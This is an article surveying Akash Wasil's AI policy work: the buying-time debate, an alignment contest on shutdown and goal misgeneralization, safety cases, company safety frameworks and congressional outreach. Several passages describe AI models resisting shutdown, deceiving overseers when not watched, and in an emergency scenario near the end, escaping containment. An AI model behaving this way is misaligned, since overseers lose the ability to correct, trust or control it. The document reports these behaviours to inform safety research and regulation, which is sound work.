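# Akash Wasil on AI policy: proof of safety, government readiness and international agreements

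## From psychology research to AI policy

Akash Wasil is an American researcher who works on how governments should handle frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. His best-known paper, "Affirmative safety" (2024), is about requiring developers to show regulators that their systems are safe. Forum readers know him better for an account of 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staffers in 2023.

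Wasil started out in psychology. After a bachelor's degree at Harvard, he became a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, with funding from the National Science Foundation, and worked on mental health programs delivered through technology. TechCongress, a fellowship that places technologists in the US Congress, says in its profile *Akash Wasil* that he changed careers because of what he learned about trends in frontier AI progress.

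The people he joined worried about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend. A capable system with other goals might resist correction. They use "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system. In 2022, mostly a small community of researchers and forum writers had these concerns. By March 2026, CNAS, a Washington defense think tank, had taken them up in *Off Target* (2026), a working paper on alignment and national security.

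Wasil published most of his early thinking on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, under what now look like two names, Akash and Orpheus16. The Effective Altruism Forum credited *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* (2022) to "Akash", and the post itself lists Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez as its writers. The sequel, *Ways to buy time*, followed a week later, and by September 2025 LessWrong was crediting it to Orpheus16, Olive Branch and Larsen (2022). A 2024 copy of his post about Congress has the words "I (Akash)". In November 2026 the same sentence on Wasil's LessWrong profile reads "I (Orpheus)", at an address that still contains his real name. Orpheus16 is therefore Wasil's later name, and LessWrong also shows it on essays he posted in 2022, before he used it.

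### Buying time

In the first of those essays, Larsen and colleagues argued that too many alignment researchers were working on the technical problem. They estimated that about 80% did so, while the other 20% were "buying time", which meant delaying artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that matches people across most intellectual work) or making the companies that build it more cautious. They wanted the share buying time to rise to between 40 and 60%.

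They argued that someone who spends a year on alignment adds one researcher-year, whereas someone who delays AGI by a year gives everybody in the field another year, including a few people who they thought might be worth 50 to 100 times the median researcher. Late delays would be worth the most, because by then the field will be larger, will know more about the systems in question, and may have AI assistants that make a year of research five to ten times as valuable. In a footnote, they roughly estimated that each hour spent buying time would yield 1.5 to 5 quality-adjusted hours of research. The argument assumed that AGI was 5 to 15 years away and that current alignment methods would probably fail.

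*Ways to buy time* supplied the concrete proposals. It ranked three highest: talking to the researchers who build AGI, demonstrating alignment failures in existing models, and holding events that bring those researchers together with people working on alignment. It illustrated the second with an imaginary company, Magma, which holds back a model it was about to release after outside testers find that the model deceives people in some contexts. Lower-ranked proposals included safety standards for AI companies, such as limits on publishing research that speeds up capabilities. These standards resembled what later became company safety frameworks, in which a developer publishes its own rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does if it finds them.

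Readers objected at once. Linch, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, compared perhaps 300 alignment researchers with perhaps 30,000 people advancing AI capabilities, and concluded that buying time is on average a hundred times less efficient than alignment research. The figure follows if each persuader cancels the work of one capabilities researcher. A year of persuasion then delays AGI by 1/30,000 of a year, which gives the 300 alignment researchers a hundredth of a researcher-year together. For the footnote's estimate to hold, a persuader has to do 150 to 500 times better than that. This isn't absurd, since one good demonstration could change a whole company's policy, but it is a strong requirement because most talks don't change any policy.

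The authors responded to criticism from Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. Habryka thought buying time might be the best use of his own career, but he expected the world to get worse if many people followed the essay's advice. He argued that a community organized around persuasion would be tempted to exaggerate and would lose its ability to think straight. He also said that telling people how powerful AGI will be often makes them want to help build it, so some of the proposed work would shorten the time available. Finally, he thought researchers who force alignment arguments into the format of machine learning papers give their readers wrong ideas of what would make an AI safe. In *Ways to buy time*, the authors said they agreed with many of these concerns and that anyone considering such work should understand them deeply first. They were still keen for more people to consider it, and they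 did not revise the share of researchers they wanted to move.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, had asked at least 19 people to make the case for working on alignment, and two gave an argument he did not find clearly flawed. He guessed that about 50 people in the world could make the case well. He therefore expected large-scale outreach to spread mostly bad arguments, and he thought the more useful proposals, such as safety standards, were jobs for the safety and governance teams inside the companies. Shah was the only judge in his experiment, and another commenter replied that most people had never practiced making the case and could perhaps learn within three months. Even so, his result challenges the weakest part of the essay. The plan to move a third of the field depended on the median trainee being good enough at this work, and the authors had only an untested impression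 that this was true.

### The AI Alignment Awards

Contests were also on the list of ways to buy time, and later that month Wasil and Olivia Jimenez opened one. To prepare for it, he had offered $20 in *Up to $500 for alignment contest ideas* for a link to a good existing framing of the alignment problem, and up to $500 for a new one that bright high-school students could follow. Wasil and Jimenez (2022) launched the contest in *Announcing AI Alignment Awards*, offering prizes of up to $100,000 but warning that most would be between $1,000 and $20,000. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, funded the contest. The organizers mainly wanted entrants who had never done alignment research, and they set two questions.

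One question was how to prevent or detect goal misgeneralization, in which an AI system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for the wrong goal. For example, a game-playing program trained on levels where the coin is always at the far right may learn to run right rather than to get the coin. If the coin is then placed elsewhere, the program still moves through the level skillfully but runs past the coin.

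The other was the shutdown problem, which is part of corrigibility. An AI system is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to guard its off switch, because it can't fetch coffee when it is off. If it is rewarded for being off, it has a reason to press the switch itself.

Entrants could submit up to 500 words, plus attachments. Junior researchers screened the entries and passed the better ones to senior judges. The announced judges were Richard Ngo, Lauro Langosco, Nate Soares and John Wentworth. An early version of the rules, which the organizers soon replaced, gave half the marks for explaining how a proposal addressed a core problem, a quarter for understanding the problem and a quarter for stating the proposal's limits.

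The choice of judges drew the sharpest comments. One machine learning researcher counted a single first-author paper at a top conference among all four. He expected outsiders to conclude that the alignment community had hundreds of thousands of dollars and no senior scientist willing to take it seriously. Wasil and Jimenez answered that very few people had thought hard about the contest's two problems, and that they had chosen the judges from that group, but the critic said he was not convinced. Their answer is a fair defense of the judging, but it does little for the contest's other purpose of raising awareness.

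The contest drew 118 entries. In July 2023, the organizers reported in *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* (2023) that seven had won final prizes of $5,000 to $16,000. The prizes totaled $61,000. The organizers had reserved larger sums, up to $100,000, for exceptional work.

The largest award went to Elliott Thornley, who proved two theorems about shutdown. Roughly, the more useful an agent is, the more situations there are in which it will try to prevent or cause the pressing of its shutdown button. The theorems hold only for agents that meet certain conditions, so Thornley looked for a condition that a designer could safely break. He chose completeness, the requirement that an agent either prefer one of two options or be exactly indifferent between them. People often break it. Someone torn between two jobs usually stays torn when one salary rises by ten dollars. An agent torn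 in this way between early and late shutdown would have no reason to spend effort changing when it is shut down. Thornley proposed training such agents by putting them in the same environment repeatedly and rewarding them for balanced choices, but admitted that the method was speculative. Soares called the entry "a great start."

Maximilian Snyder proved that two reasonable-sounding rules for such an agent contradict each other. By the first rule, if two actions carry the same chance of shutdown, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected utility (its average score, weighted by probability). By the second, if one action scores better than another both when shutdown happens and when it does not, the agent prefers that action. Snyder's proof uses a choice among four actions, and these made-up numbers produce the same kind of contradiction:

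| Action | Chance of shutdown | Score if shut down | Score if not | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 90% | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| C | 10% | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| D | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2 |

The first rule ranks A above B and C above D. The second ranks B above C and D above A. Together they make the agent's preferences circular, so anyone who proposes a solution has to give up one of the rules and say which.

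The other two winning entries on shutdown were less formal. Elliot Nelson suggested giving an agent a reason to accept shutdown. If it is unsure of its true objective and expects people to correct its beliefs before restarting it, it has something to gain from being switched off. Ethan Perez and three colleagues used language models to write 154 sets of test questions for other language models. They found that larger models more often repeated a user's preferred answer, and that more training on human feedback made models express a stronger desire to avoid shutdown.

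On goal misgeneralization, Thane Ruthenis argued that a system in training tends to learn a goal that correlates with the intended one, as evolution gave humans a love of their children and no direct concern for spreading their genes. Which goal it learns depends on the values it already has, so one can predict the outcome only step by step. Paul de Font-Reaulx pointed out that people predict each other's preferences well even in situations nobody has considered before. He attributed this to the structure of human values, in which we want one thing for the sake of another, and thought an AI could learn to use that structure. Pedro Afonso Oitavén de Sousa proposed explaining an agent through a series of simpler and simpler versions, ending with one small enough to check exhaustively. The judges liked these entries more for their understanding of the problems than for their solutions. Wentworth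 wrote that Ruthenis's proposal "isn't particularly promising, as the author recognizes."

The contest produced respectable results for one aimed at newcomers, but corrigibility remains an open research question. *Announcing the corrigibility research fund* (2026) offers more than $100,000 in prizes for work done in 2026.

### From the forums to Congress

While the contest ran, Wasil also wrote advice for people entering the field. *11 heuristics for choosing (alignment) research projects* (Orpheus16 and danesherbs, 2023) lists questions that Dane Sherburn, a recent trainee, asked himself before starting a project. They include whether he could tell a believable story in which the project reduces the risk, whether any result could change his mind, whether he would get feedback within a week, whether the work could speed up dangerous capabilities, and how easily he could drop the project.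 For *Qualities that alignment mentors value in junior researchers*, Wasil asked mentors what their trainees lacked. The mentors rarely said, even politely, that trainees needed to be smarter. The closest common answer was that trainees needed strong and concrete models of AI safety, a worked-out picture of how things could go wrong and what would help.

In another post from early 2023, Wasil argued that many proposals for governing AI face a tradeoff between usefulness and feasibility, because the measures that would reduce the danger most are the hardest to get adopted. The subject was fairly new to him. A few months earlier, he and his co-authors had admitted that they had little contact with governance researchers and had thought even less about work that involves the government.

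In March 2023 he joined the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and in May and June he met with congressional staffers. He also worked for two advocacy groups, Control AI and the Center for AI Policy, and spent time at Georgetown University. Lawfare's undated contributor biography, *Akash Wasil*, lists him as a senior research associate at the Center for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. In the summer of 2024 he supervised research fellows at the ERA fellowship in Cambridge, England.

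His projects in these years moved steadily toward national security. TechCongress mentions export controls on advanced chips, planning for AI emergencies, and data center security. Data center security matters because anyone who copies a trained AI model's weights, the numbers it has learned, can run the model. He also analyzed companies' safety frameworks, including OpenAI's.

In January 2025 Wasil became a congressional fellow. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists him with the majority staff of the House Select Committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, working on AI, semiconductors and export controls. By December, five fellows from his year had moved into permanent congressional jobs, but TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) does not name Wasil among them.

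There is little public record of his work after that. In November 2026, the newest post on his LessWrong profile was still a summary of a 2024 paper on verifying international AI agreements. Committee staff usually write in the committee's name, which may explain the lack of public writing under his own name in 2025, but neither TechCongress nor Lawfare lists a position for him after the fellowship.

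## Requiring developers to show that their AI is safe

In April 2023, soon after he joined the Center for AI Safety, Wasil published a forum post called *Shifting the burden of proof*. He argued that developers should have to produce evidence that a model is safe, and that a government body, or one the government approves, should review it. He disagreed with some of the people who work on evaluations, the tests that measure whether an AI model can do something dangerous. They treated a model as safe if testers could not find evidence of danger. Wasil had heard people say that companies should be free to release any model in which ARC Evals, a testing group now called METR, found nothing wrong.

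Wasil argued that the possible losses from AI far outweigh the gains from building it sooner. At worst, AI destroys or permanently disempowers humanity, whereas too much caution delays the benefits of safe AI by years or decades. Tests may also miss the danger, especially in a model that has reasons to hide it, and outside testers have less money, less expertise and less access to the newest models than the companies do. He compared AI developers to drug companies, which must run trials and get the Food and Drug Administration's approval before they can sell a drug.

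The point about resources holds even for someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely, because the company that knows a product best can produce evidence about it with the fewest resources. But that company also gains most from a favorable answer, so the regulator needs enough expertise to check its work. The drug comparison is also incomplete, because drug companies have an established method, the clinical trial, while Wasil admitted in a footnote that nobody had concrete answers about what evidence would show an AI model to be safe. He did not claim that the US government would probably adopt such a system.

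### Thresholds and safety cases

Wasil, Clymer, Krueger and colleagues turned the principle into a procedure in *Affirmative safety* (2024). A regulator lists the kinds of harm it is worried about and sets a risk threshold for each, which is the highest probability it will accept. The developer then submits a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its activities keep each risk below the threshold. The regulator reviews the case and decides whether the risks are under control. The co-authors left the real numbers to regulators and offered examples:

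| Harm | Example threshold |
|---|---|
| AI-enabled biological weapons create a major global security risk | 1/100,000 |
| AI-enabled cyberattack capabilities create a major national security risk | 1/100,000 |
| AI systems escape human control on a wide scale | 1/100,000 |
| Misinformation seriously threatens national security or democratic institutions | 1/10,000 |
| AI gives some group unprecedented power without adequate precautions | 1/1,000 |
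| Automation causes an economic shock that society has not prepared for | 1/1,000 |

Nuclear power was their main precedent. Reactor designers must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years. The paper also gives a limit of 0.1% on the risk of deaths from reactor accidents, which on its own makes the nuclear rule look far looser than it is. According to a footnote, the limit is 0.1% of certain other risks that Americans already face. If a person's yearly chance of dying in other accidents were 1 in 2,000, for example, the limit would be 1 in 2 million.

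### What would count as evidence

The co-authors sorted technical evidence by its source. Behavioral evidence comes from a model's outputs. It is more convincing when the test inputs are numerous, varied and representative, and when testers actively try to make the model misbehave. One example is the sandwiching experiment, in which the AI system sits between a novice and an expert. The novice gives feedback while the system learns a task, and the expert then checks whether it learned to do the task correctly or only to give answers a novice would believe. OpenAI ran a related experiment in which a model the size of GPT-2, standing in for a human supervisor, helped train the much more capable GPT-4. Sandwiching needs an expert who can recognize a wrong answer, so it becomes harder to use directly as AI systems become more capable than the experts.

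A model may also behave well only because it recognizes that it is being tested, so the co-authors wanted cognitive evidence, which comes from inside the model. Suppose two models give identical answers to a set of questions. One has learned to follow instructions, while the other follows them only when it infers that someone is watching. The developer has to tell them apart using interpretability tools, which analyze a model's internal activity. A developer could guess correctly half the time, so the co-authors suggested using 100 models, with an unknown number of deceptive ones, and repeating the test in different settings. A good result would still leave some doubt, because a tool that catches models trained to deceive might miss one that learned to deceive by accident.

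In 2024, the co-authors knew of no finding from research into models' internal mechanisms that could meaningfully strengthen a safety case. Anthropic's Jack Lindsey described more recent progress in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). His team has found it difficult to explain completely how a model works, and is shifting to safety work that can produce results within 18 months. It is having more success translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. A developer could therefore include cognitive evidence in a safety case today, but not as its main basis.

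A mathematical proof about a model's internals would be stronger. The developer would have to find a statement that implies the model is safe, and then prove it. People might be able to verify the proof even if they could not understand the model. However, the co-authors reported that nobody could yet guarantee that a powerful model reports its beliefs accurately.

Developmental evidence comes from how the developer builds the system. One example is proof-carrying code, a program that comes with a mathematical proof that it meets its specification. The co-authors thought that if researchers found a way to build powerful AI with such guarantees, governments might need to require that method above a certain level of capability, even if it cost more than current methods.

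All this evidence is about the model the developer tested. It is much less useful if a thief copies the model weights and removes the safeguards, so the paper also calls for evidence about the organization. Developers might have to show that their information security could prevent theft. Independent assessors could examine a company's safety culture, as international teams do at nuclear plants by observing work, interviewing staff and reviewing past decisions. Companies would also need emergency plans that include alerting government officials as well as their own executives. These plans could include a "kill switch" for halting a dangerous experiment, an idea Wasil had developed with Andrea Miotti in "Taking control" (2023).

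The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had already published a guide to managing AI risks, but companies could ignore it. The guide covered AI systems of all kinds, including small ones, and did not set acceptable levels of risk. NIST did recommend that development stop when a system presents unacceptable risks. Wasil and his co-authors strongly agreed, and wanted a regulator to decide when risks were unacceptable.

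### The trouble with 1 in 100,000

None of the example thresholds has a unit, so a limit of 1/100,000 could apply to each year, each model or each developer, which makes a large difference. Suppose it applies to each developer each year. Ten developers that just meet it for ten years create a combined risk of about 1 in 1,000, if their risks are independent. With the looser limit of 1/1,000, the combined risk is almost 10%. These illustrative calculations are not in the paper, but a regulator would have to do something like them because the public is exposed to all the developers at once.

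Testing alone would also take a very large number of trials to show that a risk is so small. If a model fails once in 100,000 trials on average, a tester could easily run 100,000 trials without seeing a failure. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1/100,000, the tester needs about 300,000 representative trials with no failures. This figure is not in the paper either, and it is optimistic because the risk limit covers a whole year of use. A popular model might answer a billion requests in a year. If any one of them could cause a catastrophe, a yearly limit of 1/100,000 allows a failure rate of only 1 in 100 trillion requests.

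Nuclear engineers estimate the risk of a meltdown by measuring how often pumps, valves and other parts fail, then calculating how likely those failures are to combine. Nobody can yet divide a large AI model into parts with known failure rates, so for now a developer that reports a risk of 1/100,000 will be relying heavily on expert judgment, and the regulator will have to decide how much to trust the experts.

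Critics at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, argued in 2024 that the science of AI risk is too immature for fixed limits. The best reply in *Affirmative safety* is that poor understanding is itself a source of risk. The paper quotes the physicist Richard Feynman on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Hot gas had eroded seals on earlier flights without causing a disaster, but nobody fully understood the erosion, so those flights did not guarantee that the next one would be safe. This is a good reason for caution, but it does not make a numerical limit measurable. For now, regulators could enforce specific tests and safeguards more easily than a probability.

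In "Leashes, Not Guardrails" (2025), Cary Coglianese and Colton Crum argued that AI is too varied and changes too quickly for fixed limits, and that the law should instead require companies to run good internal systems for finding and reducing risks. Wasil and his co-authors would also require some management practices, such as safety culture and emergency plans, and they confined their proposal to the most capable systems, which removes much of the variety. Their best reply is that a company can follow a sensible process and still build a dangerous model. Companies can learn from accidents with most products, but they might not be able to after a widespread loss of control.

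In the forum discussion of *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies*, in late 2023, one commenter agreed that the burden of proof should probably be on developers, but worried that they might need to build a larger model to get the evidence that would allow them to build it. Another forum reader took the demand for proof to mean that "all AI development is banned," because nobody knew what a proof of safety would look like. Approval in stages, as with drugs, would help, because a developer could use evidence from its current model to justify a slightly larger one. This works if dangerous abilities emerge gradually, but Wasil argued for shifting the burden partly because they might not.

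### Wasil's reviews of the companies

Wasil also examined what the companies promised voluntarily. In a March 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a six-month pause in frontier AI development. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an indefinite one that month. In April, Wasil co-wrote a post, *Request to AGI organizations*, asking OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic to state their positions on a pause. He reasoned that if one company named the conditions under which it would pause, others might be able to match them. A company with good reasons for silence could at least say so and say when it expected to share more. By then, seven DeepMind researchers had signed the institute's letter, but nobody from Anthropic and probably nobody from OpenAI had.

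Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, one of the first company safety frameworks, that September. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASL), with stricter precautions at each higher level. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by someone who helped METR develop the idea, says the aim was to make companies hurry to prepare safeguards. If a policy rules out training a more capable model until certain safeguards are in place, the company has a strong reason to get them ready.

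In October, Wasil complained that Anthropic had not made clear when it would pause. A critic replied that he must not have read the policy, and quoted its promise to pause whenever the company could not meet the precautions for the next level. The critic was right that the policy contained conditions. Wasil's later complaint, in the discussion of the summit policies, was narrower and stronger. He pointed out that Anthropic expected to meet the ASL-3 security requirements anyway, and that for ASL-4 it had promised only to define the level and describe its plans before going further. He wanted conditions that outsiders could check, such as a minimum score on a named test. A prediction market gave a 35% chance that the security rules would make Anthropic pause for at least a month, which made him slightly more inclined to think the rules mattered.

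He was more worried that governments would copy the policy. They might then let companies build ever larger models until an auditor proved that one was dangerous, the arrangement he had opposed in April.

Wasil preferred OpenAI's framework, published in December 2023. In *OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a January 2024 post, he praised its clear writing, examples of tests, four levels of risk, drills and "fast-track" for telling executives about sudden dangers. He also liked the name, because it prompts readers to ask what they should be preparing for. He thought there was about an 80% chance that policymakers would find the framework much clearer than Anthropic's policy.

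Wasil mainly criticized OpenAI for not describing which safeguards would be good enough. If a model could help design biological weapons, the company might train it until it stopped doing so in tests and then call it safe. Wasil thought the ability could be a sign of dangerously strong scientific reasoning, which such training would not remove. He also noted that OpenAI could use a "high-risk" model internally, even one able to do new machine learning research, and feared this could lead to very rapid, uncontrolled progress. He asked for protection of model weights and for drills at least five times a year instead of once.

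Wasil also wanted OpenAI to let the head of its preparedness team and the chair of its safety advisory group veto a release. One commenter replied that executives might then choose less cautious people for those jobs, and that a careful adviser who has to persuade executives could be better than a careless one with a veto.

OpenAI's later rules moved somewhat in the directions he wanted, though there is no evidence that his post was the reason. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* introduced Safeguards Reports, which describe the company's protections and assess whether they work. The safety group reviews the reports but still only makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership decides. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, a model that reaches the "Critical" level needs safeguards during development, even if the company does not plan to release it.

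### Anthropic and California's bills

In June 2024, Wasil discussed Anthropic's politics. California was considering SB 1047, a bill that moved toward the burden of proof he wanted. At the time, it covered models trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations at a cost of over $100 million. Developers would have had to give "reasonable assurance" that such a model was safe, and could have been liable for very large harms.

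Wasil's comment, *What is up with Anthropic's public communications?*, begins by quoting a heading and a sentence by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote that Anthropic's "public communications lead" was again warning about overregulation. Mowshowitz was referring to Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, who had argued that governments rarely give power back and said he was increasingly at odds with proposals such as licenses for AI development. Wasil added that Anthropic had joined TechNet, an industry group that opposed SB 1047, and that its policy team seemed to want almost nothing beyond voluntary commitments and optional testing. "I am disappointed in Anthropic," he wrote, but he gave its chief executive, Dario Amodei, credit for telling the Senate in 2023 that models should have to meet certain standards before release.

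A reader of the Center for AI Safety newsletter pointed out that a TechNet member doesn't have to endorse all of the group's positions. In July 2024, Anthropic stated its own position, offering to support SB 1047 if legislators changed it. It asked them to focus on punishing companies for actual catastrophes instead of enforcing safety rules beforehand. After legislators made some of these changes, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom in August that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its drawbacks, though he was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

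Critics have accused Anthropic of trying to kill the bill, while a defender described its proposals as an attempt to weaken a strong bill enough that it could pass. The August letter supports the defender's account. Still, the July request conflicted with the core of Wasil's proposal, that a regulator should act before anyone gets hurt.

In September 2025, Anthropic endorsed California's next attempt, SB 53, and Newsom signed it later that month. Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* called it a "watered-down successor," without the liability for catastrophic harm that had been the most controversial part of SB 1047. After this endorsement, Wasil's complaint that the company supported only voluntary measures was out of date. By August 2026, Anthropic faced the opposite accusation, covered in Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), that Amodei wanted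 rules so strict that only Anthropic could easily comply. Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense."

### The rules in 2026

SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They do not have to convince a regulator that a model is safe before releasing it, and they decide how much risk is acceptable. How much the law requires of a company therefore depends on what the company promises. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published such frameworks by December 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found their commitments so vague that outsiders could hardly tell whether a company had kept them. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would score 54% in the assessment, three times the median score.

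Illinois went further in 2026 with SB 315, which requires outside audits of frontier developers, as CSIS's *Illinois Mandates Third-Party Audits of Frontier Labs and Trump Lifts Export Controls* describes. The federal government arranged early access to new models that year, but the executive order behind the arrangement states that it creates no licensing requirement.

The European Union has stronger powers. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission can now evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of the riskiest models must assess and reduce the dangers. Those that sign the EU's Code of Practice also explain to regulators why they consider the remaining risks acceptable. This resembles a safety case, except that the developer proposes the acceptable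 level of risk and does not need approval before releasing a model.

In November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits, which would change over time, to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. That puts the burden of proof on the developer, as Wasil wanted, but the limits apply to capability rather than the probability of harm. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which is much easier to measure than a 1/100,000 chance of disaster. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan objected in December that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. If he is right, a company could keep its score within the limit while its models became more dangerous, and would never have to show that its safeguards were adequate.

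## Informing the US government and preparing it for AI emergencies

### Meetings with congressional staffers

Wasil's plan to shift the burden of proof would have needed a new law, and in the spring of 2023 he had little idea how Congress would react to it. He was working at the Center for AI Safety, helping to answer a request for comments on AI accountability from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department. His draft proposed licenses for frontier AI development. He asked people in AI governance how policymakers might react, but the vast majority had never spoken to a congressional staffer. He then asked his employer if he could go to Washington to find out.

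The Center agreed, and he went in May and June. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a LessWrong dialogue from late that year, covers the trip. In it, Wasil, writing as Orpheus, answers questions from another forum user, hath. Wasil had done hardly any policy work before the trip. He prepared by asking experienced people about their mistakes, role-playing meetings and reading books about Congress. Several of the 10 to 20 people he consulted encouraged him, but most were unsure, and one prominent figure in AI governance told him not to go.

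Wasil sent a short mass email to staffers who covered technology policy, saying where he worked and that he was writing a response to the NTIA. The email led to about 50 to 70 meetings. He mostly met legislative assistants and legislative correspondents, who rank below an office's chief of staff and legislative director, though he also met a few directors. Staffers introduced him to two members of Congress.

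He began by asking staffers whether they had questions or wanted to hear about his work, and they usually wanted him to start. He said he was concerned with global security risks from advanced AI, outlined his ideas for the NTIA, and paused. Some then asked about extinction, and others about deepfakes or how to regulate AI without stifling innovation or losing to China. Some needed to know what a large language model was. He later sent everyone his finished response, with a personal note to those who had shown the most interest.

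From the end of May he could also cite the Center's statement on AI risk, a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Wasil had helped draft it before the trip but expected little from it, since the Future of Life Institute had already published its letter calling for a pause. He later judged that contributing to one good sentence had over 100 times the impact of many other things he did. That may be true, but much of the statement's force came from its signatories, who included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

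Wasil found that few staffers had settled views on extinction risk and that some were already quite worried, though he had expected them to treat it as science fiction. The worried staffers still had no plans to work on it, and many were just glad that someone else was. About 10% of offices were considering introducing legislation or playing a central part in someone else's. He counted about four staffers who cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help advance a bill, and he thought most of the trip's value came from finding such people.

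Many staffers asked for draft legislation, which he didn't have. He concluded that he should have brought some, and that he should have handed out a one-page summary from the start rather than only from halfway through. His NTIA response ran to more than 20 pages, and he wished he had made it much shorter. He also regretted including loss of control in a longer list of threats and rarely making it his main point, and he said he would emphasize it more if he did it again.

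He blamed some of this caution on people already working on AI policy in Washington, who, he said, were too dismissive of new efforts and discouraged him and his peers from saying directly what they believed. He granted that some newcomers didn't understand the basic threats, that clumsy ones could do damage, and that some insiders would lose influence if they were fully direct. But he wanted experienced people to give newcomers specific advice instead of vague warnings. He also wanted the community to stop praising people who had never taken a public position.

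### How far to trust his account

Wasil was judging his own meetings, and he noted that staffers are supposed to be kind to visitors and would not tell him he had wasted their time. His better evidence is that, in a minority of cases, staffers followed up afterwards, for example by sending him drafts, asking further questions or introducing him to colleagues. There is also a selection effect, because staffers who answer an email about AI are probably more curious about it than those who don't, and Wasil did not report how many people he had emailed. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, about a gathering of activists who want to halt frontier AI development, likewise describes meetings with staffers as hard to evaluate but apparently positive.

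One reader, who had tried AI policy work in Washington in 2018, was surprised that Wasil never mentioned committees or their chairs. The reader argued that a fifth of the members hold over 80% of the power, and that the least powerful half are the easiest to meet, with staffers who see as many visitors as possible and make them all feel heard. Wasil agreed that committees are extremely important, because a bill normally has to get through one before the full chamber can vote on it, and the chair largely decides which bills the committee discusses. He said Congress had no AI committee, so an AI bill might go to any of one to three committees in each chamber, and it needed a member there willing to make it a priority. He did not say how many of his meetings had been with the offices that mattered most, so a friendly reception from 50 offices is weak evidence that a bill could pass.

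Two other groups held similar meetings but had something more concrete to offer. According to *Talking With People Who Speak to Congressional Staffers about AI risk*, the Center for AI Policy, where Wasil also worked, met more than 50 staffers while drafting a model bill. In Britain, Leticia García briefed legislators for Control AI, another of his former employers, and published *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* in May 2025. Control AI asks legislators to sign a public statement. That is far short of passing a law, but outsiders can count the signatures, which they can't do with the good impressions a meeting leaves.

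Wasil later reviewed his own post for LessWrong's annual vote on the best writing of 2023, probably between December 2024 and early February 2025, around the time he became a congressional fellow. The review is undated, but it quotes a remark by Donald Trump about cooperating with China and presents it as recent. VOA's *Chinese netizens react to Trump saying he, Xi can fix the world* dates the press conference where Trump made the remark to December 2024. LessWrong announced the results of the vote in early February 2025.

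By then Wasil thought policymakers had accepted that AI matters for national security. He thought people meeting with them should bring explanations of specific threats, draft legislative language and requests for particular agencies. He also advised people to argue from US interests, because American officials will judge any agreement by what it does for the United States, which appeals on behalf of humanity tend to ignore. The US government's usual response to a dangerous new technology is to develop it before its adversaries do. Wasil thought this approach fails for AI mainly because of misalignment, since a country gains little from being first to build a system it can't control.

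This advice is sensible, but it makes the advocate's job harder, because an official who thinks mainly about competition with China already has a reason to speed up AI development. The advocate has to persuade him that a less familiar danger outweighs that reason. *What Washington Says About AGI* (2026), which used Anthropic's Claude to search for statements by members of Congress, found both parties fixated on China. It found no substantial quotes about AI from 151 members. Awareness of AGI did not divide along party lines, which fits Wasil's warning against confident claims about what Republicans or Democrats think.

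### Three possible emergencies

In April 2024, Wasil urged people at AI companies to consider moving into government work. That July, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) published *AI Emergency Preparedness*, a paper on what the government would need such people for. They examined whether federal officials could detect a sudden AI-related threat and respond in time. For each threat, they described a plausible way it could unfold, listed how the government might detect, prevent or respond to it, and then looked for gaps.

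In the first scenario, an AI system makes a company's research two to three times faster, and its successor makes it about ten times faster. Tests suggest that the new system can tell when it is being tested, is close to being able to deceive its overseers, and may soon be able to break out of its secure environment. The safety team asks for a slowdown, but executives refuse because they fear that a less careful competitor will overtake them. Researchers still approve experiments but have no time to check them, and earlier versions of the AI designed most of the security meant to contain the new system. Within a few days to a few months, the system far surpasses the best human scientists, and the company loses control.

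In the second scenario, the company is careful and pauses development. A foreign government steals the model weights, probably with an insider's help, and continues development without the safeguards. In the third, a company publishes a model's weights after tests suggest that its safeguards will stop it from helping anyone make biological weapons. Some of the company's scientists doubt this, and within months someone finds a cheap way around the safeguards. The co-authors concentrated on prevention in these two cases because nobody can recall copied weights.

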